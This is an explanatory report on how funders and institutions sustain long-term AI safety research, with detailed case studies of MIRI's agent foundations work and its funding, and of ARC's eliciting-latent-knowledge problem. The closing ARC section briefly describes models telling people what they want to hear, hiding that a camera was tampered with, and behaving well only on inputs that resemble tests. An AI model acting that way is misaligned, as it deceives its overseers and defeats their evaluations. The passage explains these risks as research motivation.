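# How institutes, universities, companies and governments sustain long-term AI safety research

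## What long-term safety research needs from an organisation

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Alignment is the branch concerned with making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also counts avoiding harmful side effects and maintaining human oversight and control as part of alignment. It warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

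That warning explains why some of the work is slow. Researchers cannot test a method on a system that does not exist yet, so they look for principles that should hold for future systems too. Long-horizon research is work expected to take several years before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Foundational research is work on basic concepts, theory or mechanisms, rather than on testing or fixing a particular AI system. The two often go together, but a researcher can study a basic mechanism in a tiny network and have an answer within months, and an engineering team can spend five years on one safe controller without studying any basic concepts.

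### A slow question and a quick one

Nobody has computed whether the 10^100th digit of pi is even, and a sensible person would bet on it at about fifty-fifty. That bet is inconsistent with ordinary probability theory, whose axioms assign probability 1 to every statement that follows by logic and 0 to every statement that logic refutes. The digit follows by logic from the definition of pi, so a reasoner who obeyed the axioms would already know it, along with every theorem anyone will ever prove. Real reasoners don't have enough computing time for this, and the axioms don't specify what probabilities they should use in the meantime.

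The gap matters for alignment because an AI system that designs or checks another program cannot work out in advance everything that program will do, even though the behaviour follows from the code. A researcher who wants a better theory has to write down the properties that good betting should have (for instance, that no opponent can win unlimited money from the bettor), find a rule with those properties and prove that it has them. Another mathematician can check the proof in weeks or months. It may still be unclear a decade later whether those were the right properties and whether the theory applies to the neural networks that companies build.

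Unlike long-term research, a test of one released model produces a result within weeks. A tester writes 500 requests that the model should refuse, sends each one ten times and calculates the percentage of times the model complies. A rival team can repeat the test, but the result becomes outdated when the company releases a new version, and the tester has to start again.

AI may shorten part of the wait for theoretical results. Resolution is a new alignment nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) argues that the strongest models can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check a result than experimenters who are trying to improve a score. Faster proofs still wouldn't settle whether the results are relevant.

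### Four requirements

Slow work needs money that lasts, staff who stay, freedom to choose the question, and someone able to judge slow progress.

Funders commonly commit for two or three years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists large awards that include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Even awards of this size end well before a ten-year question can be answered. Some funders make longer commitments. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of the field's donors, reports that the German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million to a safety fund over three to seven years. Experimental work also needs compute, the computing capacity to train and study models, and promised compute may not be delivered, as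 reportedly happened to OpenAI's long-term safety team.

Keeping staff matters more in long-term research than in routine testing. Researchers developing a theory have not yet written most of it down, so a replacement may need a year to catch up. Companies can outbid everyone else for these researchers. Resolution offers pay well above nonprofit and academic norms but concedes that it will not match the equity leading AI companies give their employees.

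Researchers need the freedom to drop a question as well as to choose it, since early research often turns out to have asked the wrong one. A forum essay, *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, argues that company fellowships and access programmes narrow the choice by drawing outside researchers into the companies' existing frameworks, and that many funders narrow it by favouring work on the newest models over basic science with uncertain outputs. The essay's complaint that funds had grown sparse is out of date, and Resolution's grant pays for theory on a scale that hardly fits the claim about funders. But Coefficient says it is hurrying because AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. Although it regards most of its grants as worth making even if that takes much longer, a funder who feels such urgency will find it hard to wait ten years for a result.

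### Judging progress without agreed methods

In a settled science, a funder who cannot judge a proposal sends it to people who can. Particle physicists, for example, agree on what counts as a detection and how much data would establish one. AI safety lacks that common ground. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* describes a patchwork of ideas from physics, neuroscience, mathematics and computer science, with no cohesive framework and no consistent statement of the basic problem. Two able reviewers can therefore disagree about whether a paper addresses the problem at all, and checking its proofs again will not settle the dispute. Open Philanthropy met this difficulty when it commissioned reviews of papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether researchers with no result after three years are close to something deep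 or stuck.

Funders rely on what they can observe. Of Resolution's $160 million, $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. Both will be visible fairly soon, but neither measures whether the research is right. University departments count papers, which favours problems that produce a paper every few months.

People who can do better than this are scarce. In May 2026 a grantmaker at Coefficient wrote, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. A commenter who had been a temporary evaluator for another funder disagreed, saying that its part-timers study the field for a month or two and then use common sense to allocate millions. The commenter could also name five organisations able to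 absorb an extra $10 million each. The grantmaker replied that good organisations can still have funding gaps, some because they want other donors and some because they are waiting in Coefficient's queue. The grantmaker added that new staff would spend much of their time identifying what the field lacks and recruiting founders, which takes more knowledge than answering applications.

Common sense is probably a good guide to an organisation whose results other people already use, but a weaker guide to a theory that is in its third year and has produced no results. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations. It approved $10 million for an institute being set up by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after first speaking with him. That is enough time to form a view of a founder, but hardly enough to judge research that has not begun.

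### Six organisational forms

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent nonprofit | The nonprofit | Foundations and individual donors | Its board, or a main funder that declines to renew |
| Institute inside a university | The university | Outside grants and gifts, which the university administers | The university or faculty, or the funders |
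| Professor-led centre | The university | Grants that the professor wins | The professor, by leaving or changing subject; the university; the funders |
| Company team | The company | The company, from revenue or investment | Its executives |
| Public programme | The agency employs the managers; universities, nonprofits and firms employ most researchers | Taxpayers, sometimes with private partners | Ministers or the agency |
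| Individual researcher on a grant | Usually nobody | One or a few funders | The funder, by not renewing, or the researcher |

Funding varies a good deal within the rows. Resolution starts with a single funder, so the whole organisation would be at risk if that funder refused to renew. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, has spread that risk. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Public programmes can also receive private money. The backers of the Alignment Project, through which UK AISI funds outside research, include Amazon Web Services and the AI company Anthropic.

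Researchers working alone have the least organisational structure, but they face some awkward paperwork. The Survival and Flourishing Fund will not recommend a grant to an individual researcher without a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that agrees to receive the money and account for it. The researcher therefore needs the sponsor's consent too.

### How the money works

A restricted grant can be spent only on a purpose the donor has defined, while an unrestricted grant can be spent on any part of the recipient's work. The difference matters most when a research plan fails. A group with unrestricted money can change direction the same week, but a group with a restricted grant has to explain to the donor that the idea did not work and ask to spend the remainder on something else.

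Restrictions also affect runway, which is how long an organisation can keep operating on the money it already has. OSCR, the Scottish charity regulator, defines reserves in *What are reserves?* (2025) as funds a charity can freely spend on any of its purposes, which excludes restricted income. Suppose a research charity has £3 million in the bank and spends £100,000 a month. The money would last 30 months if the charity could spend it freely. If £1.8 million is restricted to a project that accounts for only £20,000 of the monthly spending, the other £80,000 has to come out of the remaining £1.2 million, which lasts 15 months. The charity then can't pay for the rest of its work, although it still has £1.5 million in its account. If the project made up £60,000 of the monthly spending, both funds would last the full 30 months. For this reason, the regulator for England and Wales, in its guidance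 *Charity reserves*, asks trustees to look at what the restrictions cover, since restricted funds can reduce the need for reserves in some areas of work.

Groups inside universities also face a charge for overheads, or indirect costs, which cover the buildings, libraries and administrators that a project uses but does not pay for directly. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps them at 10 per cent of a university project's direct costs, so a grant with $100 for the work can include up to $10 for the university. But *Indirect Costs*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, sets a minimum of 15 per cent on foundation grants, under a pilot policy that began in November 2025.

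On a project with $2 million of direct costs and no capital equipment, the cap allows $200,000 and the faculty requires $300,000. The professor can close the gap by charging the grant for rent, office costs or part of a salary that the university would otherwise have paid, or by using discretionary funds, if there are any. Otherwise, the professor can ask for a waiver, which at that size needs the approval of the dean's office, and the faculty then diverts money from its other priorities. Harvard expects at least 68.5 per cent from companies that sponsor research on campus. These rates apply to different bases, and UC Davis' *Understanding Indirect (Facilities and Administration) Costs and Addressing Common Myths* explains that foundations often treat items as direct costs that federal rules class as overhead. Even so, a research group that relies on foundation grants can cost its host institution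 more as it grows.

University employment follows the same grant cycle. Times Higher Education's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce* reports that 64 per cent of research-only staff in Britain were on fixed-term contracts in 2024–25, and links this to time-limited outside funding. Among academics who both teach and do research, 94 per cent had open-ended contracts. A professor can therefore wait ten years for an answer, but the postdoctoral researcher who does much of the daily work often has to start looking for another job when the project is half finished.

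### The main philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, which includes the whole of two funds with a wider remit. That is about 70 per cent of the funding in Manifund's table for the year, although many of the table's figures are best guesses and some money is counted twice.

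The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Each funding round takes six to eight months. Part-time evaluators study applications and recommend grants, and the donors then pay. The evaluators change every round, the rules often change, and a past grant does not guarantee another, so a group that wants five years of support has to persuade several sets of evaluators. Totals are also hard to predict. The fund estimated $14–28 million for its main round in 2026 but recommended $63.13 million. Days after the announcement, it withdrew one award because of the recipient's public statements. Individual advisers can also approve smaller "speculation grants" from their own budgets, and this money usually arrives within a month of approval.

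A group with grants from both funders is less protected than it seems, because much of the money from both now comes from one fortune. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to the 2026 main round and is paying $29.03 million of it, or 46 per cent.

Other donors are smaller or newer. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, gave about $10 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest funder. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, though by November the foundation had published no list of its AI grants. Individual researchers long relied on the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, typically in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August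 2026. Its departing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals. The Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time employee, has replaced it.

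## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: an independent nonprofit that gave up its founding research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit funded by grants and donations. It is not part of a university or company. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to make such a system safe.

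For years this meant mostly persuasion. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work. The research was on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal system would reason and act, meant as a basis for alignment. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, then the only full-time researchers, drafted the research agenda, which MIRI published in 2014.

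A chess program stands outside its board, which is much simpler than the program and contains nothing that represents it. An AI system at work in the real world is smaller than its surroundings, has no clear boundary with them and has to reason about itself. The standard mathematics of rational choice doesn't cover that case. MIRI did not expect a better theory to tell engineers how to build a safe system. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives the aim as "deconfusion", which Soares, the executive director, explained as becoming able to think about a topic without continually talking nonsense. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in ways that students today are not, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Soares wanted similar progress on concepts such as "optimisation".

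### Logical induction

MIRI rated the result in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) above its earlier work. The paper uses an imaginary stock market to develop a theory of how to bet on mathematical facts before anyone has proved them. Such facts, like the values of distant digits of pi, pose a problem for ordinary probability theory.

Each mathematical statement has shares that pay $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share, which is the probability it assigns to the statement. A price of 10 cents for "the millionth digit of pi is a 7" means a probability of 10 per cent. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process of proof settles one statement after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The traders' strategies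 must be computable in polynomial time, which means, roughly, that the computing time can't grow too quickly as the days go by.

Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for every digit, and a trader sells one share in each. About one digit in ten is a 7, so over a thousand digits the trader takes in $200 and pays out roughly $100, and the profit keeps growing as the trader sells shares in more digits. A logical inductor therefore has to bring its price to about 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. In that case a trader would use it, and the prices would have to move to match the predictions.

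The same rule keeps prices consistent with logic. For example, a program can't print both 3 and 4 as its only output. If bets on "it prints 3" and "it prints 4" each cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each, collect $1.20 and owe at most $1. Repeating this trade over many programs would earn unlimited money at no risk, so a logical inductor learns to keep the two prices from totaling more than $1, often long before it could run the programs.

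MIRI already had one simple algorithm that learned statistical regularities, like the frequency of sevens, and another that respected logical relations, like the one between the two outputs, but the two seemed incompatible. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Scott Garrabrant arrived at logical induction by trying to achieve both properties at once. Many other properties followed from the single rule about traders. For example, a logical inductor learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones, which bears on whether a system could sensibly rely on an improved version of itself.

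Garrabrant and colleagues called their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time very inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that is. Two years later Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. In his view, it was valuable because people could now write down at least one theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts.

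Philosophers and mathematicians in universities had worked on this question since at least 1950, so research on it did not depend on an institute like MIRI. But MIRI could offer concentrated time. All five authors were on its staff, and they wrote more than 120 pages on a problem that had no customer. Soares judged the two papers that led up to the result not particularly compelling on their own, and an academic on a short contract would have struggled to sustain a career on them.

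### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI was spending roughly $2 million a year and had $2.4–2.6 million in reserve. The grant would have closed much of its funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. The foundation's staff found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess, so they set out to examine the mathematics itself.

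MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months for Open Philanthropy to review. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, since a grant would pay for more recruits like them. The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano (who later founded the Alignment Research Center), Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers, and the foundation also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda was supposed to make AI safer. Advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

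The fifth result, logical induction, was the one MIRI thought best. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked the foundation to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote their own assessments.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that reasons about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy's staff summarized the advisers' view of the five items together by saying that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce as much in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

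That is a damning estimate for an institute with a $2 million budget, though it is rougher than it looks. It covers five items weighted towards the work of recent recruits, and the advisers all either came from machine learning or favoured approaches to alignment based on it. MIRI also chose the items badly. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explained that two of the papers were interesting because of how they related to each other, since the difficulty of combining their methods had led to logical induction. Reviewers who had only one of the two papers, and no write-up of the result that joined them, could hardly have seen this.

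The disagreement over relevance rested on different beliefs about AI. One adviser expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, so paradoxes about systems that prove theorems about themselves wouldn't matter much. Soares answered that rules of thumb approximate something, and that they probably won't work well if the thing they approximate would fail. He attributed most of the disagreement to two other beliefs held by MIRI: that it is much harder to align a system that nobody understands in principle, and that basic research could still change which kind of advanced AI arrives first. Reading more papers would not have settled either point. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training large neural networks on data) produced transformative AI within 20 years.

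Open Philanthropy gave $500,000. Its staff felt that they could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose an amount close to what they expected to offer strong academics, to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet its full needs. They meant part of the grant to recognise work other than the mathematics, such as MIRI's early writing on alignment, which went back to 2001, and the many hours MIRI's staff had given to the review. Another part was a hedge, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about it.

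Before the reviews came in, Soares of MIRI told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If he was right, Open Philanthropy could learn little from the unfavourable reviews. But a group doing worthless work could make the same prediction and also get unfavourable reviews. The foundation's staff saw no compelling alternative to asking experts.

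On MIRI's account, though, a favourable review would be strong evidence that a programme is good. If, to use invented figures, reviewers dismissed 90 per cent of good programmes of this kind and 99 per cent of bad ones, and reviewed the rest favourably, a dismissal would lower the odds that a programme is good by only about 9 per cent, while a favourable review would multiply them by ten.

Within about a year, a machine-learning researcher with a high reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had refused the year before. Its staff were still sceptical on balance, but they thought there was now a much stronger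 case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of great value. They had also made more grants in the area by then and worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. One review is weak evidence, and a funder who keeps asking may eventually find an admirer, but this was at least the review that confidentiality had prevented in 2016.

### Engineers, and results kept private

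MIRI's plans were already changing by the time the larger grant arrived. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, sooner than they had before. They pointed to successes such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go without any new conceptual breakthrough. The researchers had no consensus, but on average they gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. The institute therefore planned to spend 2017 on new and very preliminary research directions, and to keep that work private.

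Soares also published forecasts of the institute's progress, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), along with scores for earlier years. Of ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016, five were exactly right. Soares forecast a 1 for one area that scored 4, and a 3 in both years for another that scored 1 each time. The people doing the research also graded it, so the scores are not an independent measure of quality, but they show that even insiders had trouble predicting progress.

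In its new programme, MIRI tried to build an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure companies use to train AI. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to improve its outputs, and the resulting network is usually too opaque for anyone to say how it works. MIRI wanted another general method of optimisation that people could understand from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language close to formal logic.

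This changed whom MIRI could hire. Previously, it had known how to speed up its research only by hiring what Soares called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician. Now it thought that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. Donors were willing to pay for them, and 358 people gave $2.5 million in the 2017 fundraiser (MIRI, 2017). In *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI reported three new research staff since the fundraiser, including the Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and said it expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

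In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. One reason was the risk of helping others build dangerous systems faster. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic, which makes results more reliable by tracking the error in a calculation but doesn't speed anything up, with probability theory, which can't classify a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble. Researchers who worried about this avoided ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. Soares also saw little use in explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders, and wanted staff to spend the time on research.

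The institute expected the policy to make hiring harder, reduce feedback from outside scientists, and make it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved support. Soares wrote that MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and that it had become workable partly because money was less scarce. Few other kinds of organisation could have made the same choice, since academics need publications to get their next job.

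Outsiders found even the published work hard to assess. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* described it as requiring considerable belief in MIRI's long-term vision, but also as work that few people outside the institute would ever produce. Donors had to judge the private work by the staff's reputation.

Abram Demski, one of the researchers, later judged the secrecy a mistake in practice. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, which slows it down significantly, contrary to some views at MIRI. Demski also could never see what would happen if the institute did find something good enough. This is one person's experience, but it contradicts MIRI's 2018 forecast of a significant net gain in speed. Demski still thinks some work should stay private.

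The attempt lasted about three years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments. Agent foundations research continued with a smaller share of the institute's attention. Garrabrant was developing Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world, and Vanessa Kosoy was working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where every hypothesis the reasoner can consider may be false.

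### Ample money

When a nonprofit drops its research, the natural guess is that its donors stopped paying. That isn't what happened here.

| Year | Spending | State of the research | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Agent foundations | Income of $1.6 million |
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million (planned) | Private exploratory work begins | $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy; $2.5 million from the fundraiser |
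| 2020 | $7.7 million, the peak | Leaders give up on the 2017 programme | Grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy |
| 2021–2022 | $5.4 million in 2022, the lowest since 2019 | Search for new plans | Two gifts in 2021 worth about $20 million |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Agent foundations team closes | $16 million in reserve at the end of the year |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | A small amount of in-house alignment research | $10 million in reserve before new donations |

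In December 2020, when Soares announced the failure, MIRI was so well funded that it didn't hold its usual winter fundraiser. Five months later it received the largest donation in its history. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes an anonymous cryptocurrency investor's gift of digital tokens, which the institute sold for $15.6 million. It could spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Long-term researchers rarely get five years of assured income, but MIRI had just given up the programme that could have used it. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million.

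MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. MIRI (2024) reported that it had begun to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and had not needed a fundraiser since 2019. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. The agent foundations team closed in June 2024.

### The part played by timelines

MIRI's leaders gave a different reason for stopping. Soares wrote in 2020 that they had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given when they expected AGI and how hard they expected alignment to be. MIRI wrote in its June 2024 newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic about agent foundations producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of the institute's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine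 years away.

If a theory needs 20 years of work and AGI is nine years away, a reserve that pays salaries for 20 years won't get it finished in time. More money does little unless extra staff can shorten the work, as MIRI had tried to do in 2018 by hiring engineers.

Yet short timelines can't be the whole explanation, because the same belief had earlier led MIRI to expand. In 2017 MIRI opened new lines of research partly because AGI might arrive sooner, and in 2018 Soares argued that it should recruit quickly because haste was essential. The belief became a reason to stop only after three disappointing years, when MIRI faced a lack of results and a shortage of time together, either of which would have been tolerable alone.

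By 2024, MIRI's main aim was to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. A halt is useful because it gives people time for other work, and slow theoretical research is an obvious candidate. A reader of that year's newsletter asked why MIRI would not at least act as fiscal sponsor, handling the money while the researchers raised it themselves. A staff member replied that the institute still supported some alignment research and was open to more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations, although the staff member was glad that the work existed. The leaders therefore doubted this line of research as well as the time available for it. Soares and Yudkowsky also think that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability and should first find ways to make people more intelligent, a view that gives them less reason to support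 today's theorists even during a long halt.

MIRI also changed course because public and political interest in AI risk grew quickly in 2023, and its leaders were surprised by how reasonably people outside the field responded. They thought advocacy was unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than the alternatives.

The decision to end the research rested with the few people who had believed in it most. According to the newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and "sponsored" the agent foundations team, and once they lost confidence, no one else at the institute protected it. Open Philanthropy had doubted the research from the start but kept funding MIRI until at least 2020.

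Opinion inside MIRI of what the research achieved is more favorable than the decision to give it up suggests. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in 2025, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The same employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing.

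### Paying for a new mission

MIRI did not know whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund advocacy. By late 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff, including its leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, and a second team working on how governments could enforce a halt. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It prefers to hold two years' spending, or $16 million, so it set out to raise the other $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years.

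MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, of which $1.6 million was matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports about 350 donors. The 155 who had given before supplied 62 per cent of the individual donations, so much of the old support survived the change of mission. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $10 million. Together, these gifts were worth nearly four times the fundraiser's total. They brought the reserves to roughly $26 million, a little over three years' spending at the planned rate, and freed MIRI from a year of fundraising.

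### What became of the researchers

The agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's leaders decided to separate completely from the team after considering two alternatives. They could have given the team a different focus, or made it a separate group that raised its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, as the research group AI Impacts did.

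The change took time away from research well before anyone lost a salary. Demski wrote in August 2024 that discussions about the team's future, and later grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of the first half of the year. More than a month after leaving, Demski had no funding and had opened a page on Patreon, a website where members of the public can support someone's work with regular payments. Demski did not expect Patreon to become the main source of income, but found it more appealing than repeatedly justifying the work to grantmakers.

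Demski continued roughly the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised. The main project was still "tiling agents", the study of when a system that can rewrite itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. To preserve them, the system has to be able to trust its successor, a problem close to the one that logical induction addresses when a reasoner learns to trust its own later beliefs. Demski planned to work in the open from then on and had begun to hold some research calls in public.

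Others tried to help the team continue elsewhere. One supporter, commenting on the June newsletter, had drafted an open letter against the closure but changed their mind after talking to the researchers. They now thought the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in the work, where the researchers could raise their own money and set their own agenda. They had spent several weeks helping the team find fiscal sponsorship and plan such an organisation. The plan looked likely to work for most of the researchers individually, but they had not agreed on a leader or a common programme. In the short term, they would probably use an umbrella body that handled the accounts for people pursuing separate ideas. Another commenter thought this was the right way to start, since pressing researchers to unite too early could limit their freedom to explore.

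Individual grants suit this kind of work because a mathematician needs little equipment, and because no executive can suddenly close the whole programme when each researcher has a separate grant. But these grants don't replace what the institute supplied. "Logical Induction" had five authors on one payroll, and it grew out of two earlier papers that Garrabrant had written with other MIRI researchers. Independent researchers can still collaborate, but each has to find money separately, their awards may run out at different times, and none of them can easily hire and train a successor.

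Infra-Bayesianism outlasted its support at MIRI in another way. ALTER (2024), a nonprofit in Israel, reported that the work was continuing, with contributions from junior researchers in the MATS training programme. ALTER was itself separating from this research, and hoped that new money from ARIA, a British government research agency, would support mathematical AI safety more widely.

By 2026 far more money was available for theory than when the team closed, but much of it, like Resolution's grant, went to organisations that hire staff. Individuals had lost a main source of grants when the Long-Term Future Fund closed.

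## Two nonprofits built around one research idea: the Alignment Research Center and LawZero

MIRI had a broad mission and changed its research when its leaders lost faith in that work. Other independent groups are narrower, with nearly everyone they hire working on one idea of the founder's. Two examples are the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group in Berkeley, and LawZero, a much more expensive laboratory in Montréal. Language models learn from text that people wrote and answers that people approved, so they learn to produce what a person would say or like to hear, which is sometimes false. The founders of both groups worry about this. ARC hopes to address it by working out what happens inside such models, and LawZero by building a different kind of model.

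### Getting a model to report what it knows

Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, founded ARC in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of a two-week visit, illustrates the group's first problem with an example. Engineers hoping to prevent bank robberies train a model to predict what a security camera will show. A burglar then tampers with the camera. The model predicts that the footage will look fine, although at some level the model contains information that the footage no longer shows what is happening. ARC named the task of extracting that hidden information "eliciting latent knowledge".

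The obvious method, asking the model questions and rewarding the answers that people judge to be right, can't reliably teach it to report the burglary, because the judges have only the footage. A model that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe scores at least as well as one that reports the burglary. The two models' answers differ only where the judges are wrong, so developers can't use the judges' marks to tell them apart. The announcement of *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's picture of the world and a human one.

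The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered outsiders prizes for proposals to solve the problem. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The contest attracted a lot of attention for less than the cost of a few researchers, but the problem remained unsolved.

### The search for explanations

ARC itself looked for explanations of what networks do. If researchers understood why the model normally predicts clean footage, they might notice when it makes the same prediction for a different reason, such as a tampered camera. To do this rigorously, they need to define exactly what counts as explaining a neural network, and that has become ARC's main subject.

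*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the group's researchers, illustrates the reasoning ARC wants with the problem of estimating what fraction of the first billion or so whole numbers have an even count of prime factors, as 6 (2 × 3) does and 8 (2 × 2 × 2) does not. A tester who checked 1,000 of them at random and found 520 with an even count would estimate 52 per cent. An estimator of ARC's kind starts at 50 per cent, because it has been given no reason for either count to be more common, and treats each check as information about that number alone. After the same 1,000 checks, its estimate is about 50.000002 per cent. It would rise further only if someone supplied a reason to expect even counts to be more common among the unchecked numbers too.

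Sampling usually works, but a dangerous model might have learned to behave well on anything that resembles a test. Its good behaviour on 1,000 tests would then be weak evidence of how it will behave on the input that matters. ARC calls estimates that avoid this inference "mechanistic", though its researchers admit they cannot yet define the word exactly.

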